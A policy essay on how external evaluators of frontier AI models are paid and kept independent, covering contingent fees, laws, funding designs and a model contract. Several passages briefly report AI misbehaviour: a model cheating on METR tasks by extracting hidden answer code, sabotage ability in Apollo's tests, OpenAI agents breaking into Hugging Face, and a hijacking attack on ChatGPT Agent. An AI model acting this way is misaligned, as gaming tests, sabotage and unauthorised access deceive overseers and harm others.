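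In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code provides for external evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications the external evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), for an online workshop planned for 15 July, described these requirements as critical to the credibility of the evaluations but didn't mention fees. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act would be an easy model to follow, since companies and auditors in the EU already work under it.

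A discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act" by federal legislators would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs, which large developers would hire for audits, according to DLA Piper. As of July 2026, it was still a draft. Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work there.

A federal law could displace the Illinois fee rule. Under the Illinois act, a developer may comply with a designated federal law instead, provided that law requires independent audits on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress required audits but didn't ban success fees, the state's emergency management agency would have to decide whether the federal terms met that standard. It would have good reason to decide they didn't, because an auditor on a success fee isn't independent in the sense the Illinois act requires.

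Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, helped develop the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum and has adopted it. The standard covers the access and resources an evaluator needs. For example, SecureBio aims to test a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release. A voluntary standard can take effect much sooner than the state laws and can cover tests before release, which the Illinois fee rule doesn't. But a developer that dislikes the terms can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted them.

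### When does an accountant's code apply?

An accountant who audits an AI developer is still bound by professional duties. Whether those duties forbid the test clause depends on which code applies and what kind of work the accountant is doing.

The international code bans contingent fees for all assurance engagements, so a firm that follows it can't accept the test clause for an AI audit. The AICPA's ban is narrower, and an audit of AI safety controls doesn't by itself trigger it. If the firm also audits the developer's accounts, the ban covers the AI audit too. If the firm does only the AI audit, the clause should still fail under the general requirement that accountants be independent when they give assurance.

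This matters in California because AB 1405 relies on the AICPA's code. Licensed accountants who perform an assurance engagement automatically meet the law's independence standards if they follow the profession's own standards, including the AICPA's independence requirements. Accountants have dealt with success fees for financial audits, but for an accountant who audits only a developer's AI controls, both AB 1405 and the AICPA's code depend on a general rule about independence. The legislature may have assumed that the profession had already dealt with success fees for these audits too.

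Whether a contingent fee is allowed also depends on whether the work counts as an audit or as advice. Suppose a developer hires an accounting firm to improve its safety controls, and pays half the fee when the controls meet an agreed standard. If the firm does no audit or similar work for the developer, this is advice, and the AICPA has allowed contingent fees for such advice since its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. But if the developer then tells customers that an accounting firm has checked its controls, they may think the firm gave an independent opinion, when it was an adviser whose fee depended partly on the result.

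Many of the people best able to test AI models are engineers, biologists or security researchers, and accounting bodies have no authority over them unless they are also accountants. Audit laws may still hold them to some professional rules. Article 37 requires platform auditors to have proven professional ethics, based in particular on "adherence to codes of practice or appropriate standards", but does not specify which code. The Illinois act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". That phrase comes from accounting, so a court might read it as requiring the independence that accountants expect of an auditor.

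In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) criticise this gap. Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for AI auditors, and they argue that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". They founded an AI assurance company and would benefit if that profession existed, but they are right about the missing institutions. They go too far in suggesting that the law forbids evaluators to have research relationships with the developers they audit. The law forbids financial interests, and a joint research project doesn't look like one if no money or shares change hands.

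Where these laws don't apply, an evaluator with no professional licence may be free to accept a fee tied to the results. Suppose a developer in a state without an AI audit law offers such a fee for a safety test before releasing a model. A firm bound by the international code must refuse the fee if the test is an assurance engagement. A specialist laboratory could accept it unless it had adopted a standard that forbids such fees, but it would risk its reputation if the terms became known.

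### Who can punish a breach?

The four laws place the risk on different parties.

| Law | Who faces the sanction | Sanction | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Now |
| Illinois act | The developer | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Audits start in 2028 |
| SB 813 | The IVO | Suspension or loss of designation | The agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 |
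| AB 1405 | The auditor | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another authority | Registration starts by 1 January 2029 |

The European fines are by far the largest. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's audits, gives the figure as 6% of revenue. That would be $30 million for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the Illinois act. Illinois could fine the same company at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of its revenue. Most developers covered by the act will have higher revenue, so the fine would be an even smaller share of it.

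There is also some doubt about whether Illinois can fine a developer for the fee alone. The act's list of violations that lead to a penalty doesn't include tying an auditor's pay to results. It does include failing to have an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)", and the fee ban is part of subsection (d). The Attorney General could make a strong argument that an audit paid for with a success fee doesn't meet that requirement, though the developer would reply that a third party did carry out an audit.

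Under the Illinois act, only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and users of the report can't sue over a violation. The act is meant to remove the bonus, but it doesn't penalise the auditor or raise the auditor's expected loss from a false pass. Only other laws and the risk to its reputation would deter an auditor from taking a secret bonus.

California's AB 1405 takes almost the opposite approach by punishing the auditor. Removal from the registry would be severe for a firm that does only covered audits, because it could no longer conduct them in the state. A large accounting firm is in a different position. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant broke the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

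Before removing an auditor, the agency must offer a chance to "cure or contest" the violation. It isn't obvious how an auditor could cure a success fee after issuing the report. Deleting the clause wouldn't fix an audit already done under it, so a proper cure would probably require another firm to repeat the audit.

An IVO that loses its designation under SB 813 could apparently keep auditing if it stayed on the AB 1405 registry. But the agency might act under both laws, since the same clause would raise doubts about the auditor's independence under each.

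A regulator can't penalize payment tied to results without first finding the clause that sets it. Illinois requires the audit report to describe any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work and how the auditor manages such conflicts, but not the terms of payment. The developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the state, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The act protects employees who report violations only if they work for the developer and are responsible for dealing with safety incidents. A finance employee is more likely to see the auditor's contract, but would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

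AB 1405 gives insiders a better way to report violations, because it bars auditors from preventing employees from going to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or retaliating against those who do. An employee who sees the test clause in a contract can therefore, in principle, report it safely. Any member of the public can also report misconduct on the agency's website. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years, although the law doesn't specifically mention the contract.

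Mandatory disclosure would make it easier to find a clause that ties an auditor's pay to results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors and developers to disclose their financial relationships, and for standard terms of engagement that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Standard terms would make an unusual bonus easier to notice, and an inspector with access to the contracts could look for one without waiting for an employee to complain.

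## How are evaluators of frontier AI models paid?

As of late November 2026, no explicit contingent fee for a safety evaluation of a frontier AI model was publicly known. Some evaluators take no money from the developers whose models they test. Others charge a fee but refuse to let it depend on what they find. Nearly all still need something only the developer can give, such as access to an unreleased model or permission to publish.

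The main evidence that evaluators aren't paid contingent fees is the word of the parties. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and that "No payment is ever contingent on the results". The post also reproduces sample contract terms, one of which makes the contract's terms confidential, so outsiders can't check the promise against the contracts.

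### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and developers usually charge by the token, so free tokens amount to free computing.

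Most of METR's income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since commitments may cover several years.

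METR has become stricter about its donors. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier developer. This removes a conflict of interest, because an employee who owns shares in a developer gains from a favorable report much as the developer does. Other donors may also have preferences. For example, someone who gives out of fear of AI might value an alarming report more than a reassuring one. But a general donation doesn't depend on the conclusion of any particular evaluation.

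Under a similar policy, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, which it has audited. AVERI's representative Miles Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for that audit, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

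Whether free credits are a form of payment depends on how the evaluator uses them. Credits that it uses to test the developer's model make the work possible without enriching the evaluator, much as the keys to a warehouse let an auditor count the stock. METR says that it also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. Those tokens are closer to income, because they save METR money that it would otherwise have to raise.

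A large enough donor can reduce this dependence. Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and its *Funders* lists an October 2026 grant of about $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI publishes the amount and date of every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can see how heavily it relies on any one donor.

### Evaluators that charge, and government institutes

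Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as inspectors in other industries do. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for fair market value but refuses work if its pay depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation.

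Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its owners while pursuing a stated public mission. Its ban on contingent fees now matters more because owners may gain from extra revenue.

Investors also fund some evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. The funding makes it easier for Vals AI to withstand losing a client this year, though investors will expect it to win more clients later. Irregular, a commercial security firm, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, which reviewed Irregular's report before publication. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, presumably including Irregular, but some decline payment.

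Taxpayers fund government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so these institutes don't need fees from developers. They can also find serious faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and could then take over a session about half the time. But OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary, so even a government tester depends on the developer's cooperation for early access.

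### What a developer can withhold

Evaluating a model involves enough judgement for such dependence to matter. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR published both estimates and said that neither was robust. An evaluator with an interest in making the model look less capable could have published only the lower one and defended it as the result of the standard method.

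An evaluator's most obvious risk is losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, warned that evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping". These are predictions, based on the same logic as concerns about financial auditors who depend on repeat business.

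In November 2026, however, OpenAI signed new agreements with two evaluators that had reported unfavorable results for its models. In February, Apollo Research found GPT-5.3-Codex better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, with near-perfect scores on the test tasks (*Scheming research*). METR reported in June that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by November, so the agreements don't show how it would treat a critic when under less pressure.

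An evaluator can replace a client more easily than it can replace early access to a developer's models. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations on its website, and developers took part in 19 of them. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

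Developers also control how long the access lasts. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, but it got four and had to narrow the test. The evaluators' own standard says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. These cases show that evaluators are in a weak position, but they don't show that developers give less time to evaluators who criticize them.

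OpenAI's sample terms also require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing, and its communications and legal team reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it checks such reports for confidential information and factual errors. METR says it had the same informal understanding and changed none of its conclusions. However, it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If a developer blocked a report, the contract might also stop the evaluator from saying so.

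There is less evidence on shares held by evaluators' staff. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that evaluators may recruit people from AI companies who still hold shares, because employees often have to wait before selling them, but they give no example of this happening. If an evaluator's employee owned $2 million of a developer's shares, an adverse report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the employee $20,000. Apollo's rule on financial interests is a sensible way to address this conflict.

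Personal ties are better documented. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people who worked on one of its reports had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It says its conflict-of-interest policy weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. A complete ban on such ties would be hard to follow, because most people with the necessary expertise have worked with a developer's staff.

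A firm that both consults and evaluates has a conflict of interest. The consulting firm Accenture is embedding evaluators at Anthropic while another part of its business helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. The idea that Accenture would soften a report to protect this relationship is an inference. Koivula and Tlaie see a similar risk when evaluators later take jobs at the developers they assessed.

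A developer might even buy its evaluator. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it isn't hoping for one.

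### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, developers began letting evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for work in which an outside evaluator has employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR took no payment from OpenAI for that investigation.

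Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised employee-like access too. Anthropic then announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, explaining that the work was urgent and that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. It said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. This explanation is reasonable for a pilot, but for now the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator.

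On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC noted that developers still had to work out who would fund the evaluators, what the evaluators could see and to whom they would report. A success fee would be hard to reconcile with the word "independent", but the accord is not legally binding.

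OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The public statements don't show who is right, but embedded evaluators rely on what employees tell them, and employees who fear for their jobs are likely to tell them less.

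On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It plans a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
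- Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

If Apollo and METR follow their published policies, OpenAI is paying Apollo a market price and METR nothing. Goodfire's work looks more like advice than an audit, since OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience. Zvi likewise compares it to contract work for OpenAI.

OpenAI says the assessors will get some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this will help the assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI also says it wrote the rules with the assessors' input, to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the arrangement is only a first phase.

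Critics reply that this isn't the employee-like access that Altman promised. Zvi welcomes the agreements but points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves members of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but most of the limits the article describes are in the published terms. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed.

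Publication rules vary between the four. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours but also lets OpenAI keep some true statements out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

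### A contract with six clauses

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test a model before release, on these terms:

1. The developer pays $400,000 on delivery of the report.
2. It pays another $100,000 if it releases the model by 1 March.
3. It may renew the contract for its next model, at its discretion.
4. The evaluator may not publish without the developer's written approval.
5. The developer provides $600,000 of computing credits, and can withdraw unused credits at any time. The evaluator needs half of them for the test and will use the rest for its own research.
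6. If the model fails, the developer pays $150,000 for a re-test, which costs the evaluator $50,000 to carry out.

The fee on delivery isn't contingent as long as the developer can't reject a report it dislikes. But if early tests go badly and the developer cancels the project, the evaluator never delivers a report and may earn nothing. The contract should cover that case, as well as one where the evaluator finishes its work but can't reach a conclusion. Apollo, for example, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

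The release bonus is a contingent fee because it depends on an event that the report influences. If the developer has a 90% chance of meeting the release date after a favourable report and a 30% chance after an adverse one, the evaluator earns $60,000 more, on average, for a favourable report.

The prospect of renewal isn't a contingent fee, but in this example it creates twice as much pressure as one. Suppose another contract would bring the evaluator $300,000 in profit, and an adverse report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. A favourable report then adds $120,000 to the evaluator's expected profit.

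The developer's veto over publication mainly affects readers, and it counts as a contingent fee only if some payment depends on publication. If the evaluator writes six favourable reports and four adverse ones, and the developer blocks two of the adverse ones, 75% of the published reports are favourable instead of 60%. An evaluator that needs publications to attract donors or clients may also soften a report to get it approved.

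The research credits are payment in kind. They would be contingent if the contract let the evaluator keep them only if the model passed. The developer instead has discretion over them, so they influence the evaluator much as the prospect of renewal does. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing the $300,000 of credits by 20 percentage points, a favourable report is worth another $60,000 to the evaluator in expectation.

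The re-testing clause mixes ordinary pay with a contingent fee. Of the $150,000, $50,000 covers the extra work. The other $100,000 is profit that the evaluator earns only by failing the model, so it rewards false alarms. An unpaid re-test would instead discourage the evaluator from reporting a failure, because doing so would cost it $50,000.

The re-testing profit only partly offsets the other clauses. Together, the clauses still favour a good report by $240,000 on average. The balance can also reverse if the evaluator learns that the developer has already decided not to renew and will withdraw the research credits anyway. Only the release bonus and the re-testing profit then remain, and the evaluator gains $40,000 by failing the model. Removing each incentive is therefore safer than trying to balance them.

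| Original clause | Redraft |
|---|---|
| Fee on delivery | The fee is due 30 days after delivery of a report on the agreed tests, whatever it concludes and even if it reaches no conclusion. If the developer cancels, it pays for the work done so far. |
| Bonus on release date | Delete it. If the developer needs a quick report, it pays in advance for a larger team. |
| Renewal at the developer's discretion | The developer commissions three evaluations at the start. It can cancel only for a listed breach, such as a security failure, and the evaluator may publish the reason. |
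| Publication veto | The developer has 15 working days to point out errors and request redactions of listed kinds of confidential information. The evaluator controls its conclusions and says whether any redaction matters to them. |
| Free computing credits | The developer provides $300,000 of credits for the test at the start and can't withdraw them. The report states their value. The evaluator buys the computing for its own research elsewhere. |
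| Extra pay for re-testing | A fee of $450,000 covers two rounds of tests. The second round checks the developer's fix after a failure, or tries new tests after a pass. |

The redrafted publication clause follows a Financial Express columnist's distinction between correcting facts and controlling the evaluator's conclusions. The redrafted renewal clause only postpones the problem, because by the third evaluation the evaluator will again be hoping for another contract. Ruling out a further term would remove that hope, but the developer would then have to start again with an evaluator that doesn't know its systems.

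An evaluator may struggle to get these terms on its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. A developer that dislikes the new terms can offer the original contract to another evaluator, so the new terms would be much easier to get if evaluators agreed on them together or the law required them.

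## Which ways of paying AI auditors would weaken the link to the result?

A developer has less power over an auditor if it can't decide what the auditor earns. The usual proposal is to pay auditors from a fund or a government budget. But the developer can still reward a favourable report if it chooses the auditor, sets the fee and decides whether the auditor gets more work.

### Four decisions about payment

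In an earlier example, an adverse opinion cost an auditor $303,000 on average because it made the client more likely to leave. If a fund paid the auditor but each developer still picked its own auditor every year, an adverse opinion would cost the auditor just as much, because the developer could switch auditors the next year.

Suppose the fund picks the auditor for three years, but the developer sets the fee each year. If the developer offers $500,000 for next year's audit after a favourable report and $420,000 after an adverse one, it has created an $80,000 bonus for a favourable report. The developer could also set the fee so low that the auditor can cover its costs only by skipping tests.

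A company can pay for a review without controlling it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) includes this among several precedents for AI.

Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. Meta put in $130 million to cover six years, and nobody can end a member's contract without the trustees' consent. Meta therefore can't dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

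| Design | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the fee | Who decides on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | The developer | The developer | The developer and auditor | The developer |
| Voluntary pool | Developers | The pool's managers | The pool's managers | The pool's managers, but developers can leave |
| Compulsory levy | Developers | A regulator or separate administrator | The same body | The same body |
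| Insurer | The insurer, from premiums | The insurer | The insurer and auditor | The insurer, but the developer can change insurers |
| Customers | Customers | Customers | Customers and the auditor | Customers |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator offers its services | Donors and the evaluator | Donors |
| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government | The government | The government |

Under any of these designs, a developer that can refuse access to its models can also veto the choice of auditor.

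Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the auditee and recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well each works. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. The Gujarat experiment supports changing several of the four decisions together, but can't show which change matters most.

### A voluntary pool or a compulsory levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at mid-2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate evaluators that work with a single company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide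 the initial funding.

If five developers each paid $30 million a year, the fund would have $150 million a year, enough for 375 evaluators if each costs $400,000 a year including computing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, so the fund could run out of evaluators to hire before it had spent its money.

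The fund's main weakness is that developers could stop contributing. If one of the five left, the fund would lose 20% of its income. Its managers would then have a reason to choose evaluators that contributors like, even though no contribution depends on a particular report. The International Accord, an agreement on safety in garment factories, has the same weakness, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Clothing brands fund it through sliding-scale fees, but only if they choose to sign.

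Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to pay fees. A public or non-profit oversight body would decide which independent verification organisations (IVOs) were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, and assign and pay the IVOs. Developers could object to an IVO that lacked the right expertise or had a documented conflict of interest, but couldn't pick a replacement.

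To win an assignment, an IVO would submit a plan for what it would test and how. A committee would first reject plans that lacked the necessary expertise or security, then compare the costs of the rest. The administrator would pay in stages for agreed work, and wouldn't pay more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating doubtful tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat.

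Making companies pay has precedents. The PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, can take legal action against companies that don't pay its fees. But those companies still choose their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a precedent for the levy and not for assigning IVOs. Drug regulation is a closer precedent, because US drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992 and can't take their applications to a rival reviewer.

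A levy would spare taxpayers the direct cost, though developers might pass some of it on to customers. It would also create work for evaluators, including some of the people proposing it. Chowdhury, for example, founded and runs Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company.

### Insurers and customers

An insurer that covers a developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has reason to want an accurate report. Miles Brundage expects insurers to act quickly. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports his view that they could demand evaluations before covering AI developers or businesses that rely on AI. The AI Underwriting Company has donated to his institute, AVERI, and two of the company's staff are among Brundage's co-authors. They may well be right about insurers, but the company has an interest in the idea.

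An insurer cares only about losses it has to cover. Suppose a thorough audit would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. That reduction is worth $50 million a year to the people who might be harmed. If the insurer's policy pays out at most $100 million, the reduction is worth only $500,000 a year to the insurer, which wouldn't spend $1 million a year on the audit. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks may be global and hard to insure, and argue that strong liability laws are needed to give developers a reason to pay for rigorous evaluations.

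A company that both certifies and insures an AI system would have its own money at risk if it gave a false pass. The combination has a long history. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It later became the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection organisations.

But the company would also earn the premium only if it certified the system. Suppose the premium is $3 million, any claim would cost the company $50 million, and the chance of a claim is 10% for a deficient system and 1% for a sound one. The company would then profit on average from certifying any system with less than a 56% chance of being deficient. If it capped the payout at $20 million, it would profit on average even from certifying a system it knew was deficient.

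An insurer that also acted as certifier would face another conflict after an accident. It could avoid paying by showing that the developer had broken the policy's safety conditions, but that might mean admitting that its own certificate was wrong. A separate certifier would remove this conflict, provided that the insurer didn't choose or pay it.

Customers have a more direct interest in whether an AI system works, but each may be unwilling to pay for an audit alone. Suppose a $1 million audit would save each of 500 businesses $10,000. None would buy it alone, even though together they would save $5 million. A small surcharge on businesses' AI spending could pay for such audits. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* puts that spending at $37 billion in 2025, so a 0.1% surcharge would have raised $37 million.

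An audit that customers pay for could still neglect harm to other people. A bank might test carefully whether an AI system predicts which borrowers will default, but test less carefully whether it wrongly refuses loans. Some customers may even prefer a lenient audit. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl suggests that they may see minimal checks as a sign that the developer is focusing on features.

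Customers may also be unable to get the information an auditor needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to provide complete, credible and timely information.

### Donors and governments

A donor usually has less at stake in a particular report than the developer does. A grant is also more secure than free computing that a developer can withdraw. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts grant money as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control.

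When the grant ends, the evaluator has to please donors again. Raising enough money from donors can also be slow. By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff.

Donors' interests also affect which risks get attention. If donors pay only for work on catastrophic risks, nobody may test whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly, even if every evaluation they fund is impartial. Kalkar and colleagues think current plans for IVOs have this problem, and want IVOs to cover everyday uses of AI as well.

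Government evaluators can choose subjects that donors and customers neglect. But taxpayers must fund them, and changes of government can affect their budgets and priorities. A government that hopes to attract AI investment may also prefer reassuring results. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, but few countries could match that.

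Joint testing doesn't fully solve this problem. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenyan researchers designed tests involving fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run the models itself, and they can't tell whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone. But a government that relies on another country to run its tests has limited control over them.

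A public body and an industry can also share the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, independently of the funders and of each other. An AI institute with this structure would rely less on either funder, though both might welcome a reassuring result.

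### Could licensed auditors compete without becoming lenient?

Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that developers choose their own auditors. They argue that governments lack the technical skill and speed to regulate AI in detail, and that industry isn't accountable to voters for the standards it writes. Under their plan, the government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, but could switch at any time.

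The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, they couldn't compete by being lenient, because any that failed to achieve the outcomes the government set could lose its licence. Competition would also encourage investors to fund better ways of testing AI. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

Fathom, a policy non-profit, supports a voluntary version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive market of licensed IVOs, which developers would use to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. But a developer that finds every IVO too strict could leave the scheme. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would remove that option for the largest developers by requiring an assessment from a licensed IVO every six months.

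Scholl thinks licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) wouldn't stop them from competing to be lenient. The government approved the credit rating agencies too, and banks still chose the most lenient one. He argues that IVOs would do the minimum the government allowed and compete on speed and cost.

Hadfield and Clark could accept much of that prediction, because their plan is meant to make regulators cheaper and faster once they meet the required standard. The two sides disagree about whether the government would notice and act when a regulator fell below that standard.

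For some risks, the government could quickly notice that a private regulator was failing. Suppose the regulator oversees self-driving cars that should have about 100 accidents a year but have 150. If the accidents are independent, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if a regulator overlooks a model's ability to help terrorists build a biological weapon, years may pass without an attack that would reveal the mistake.

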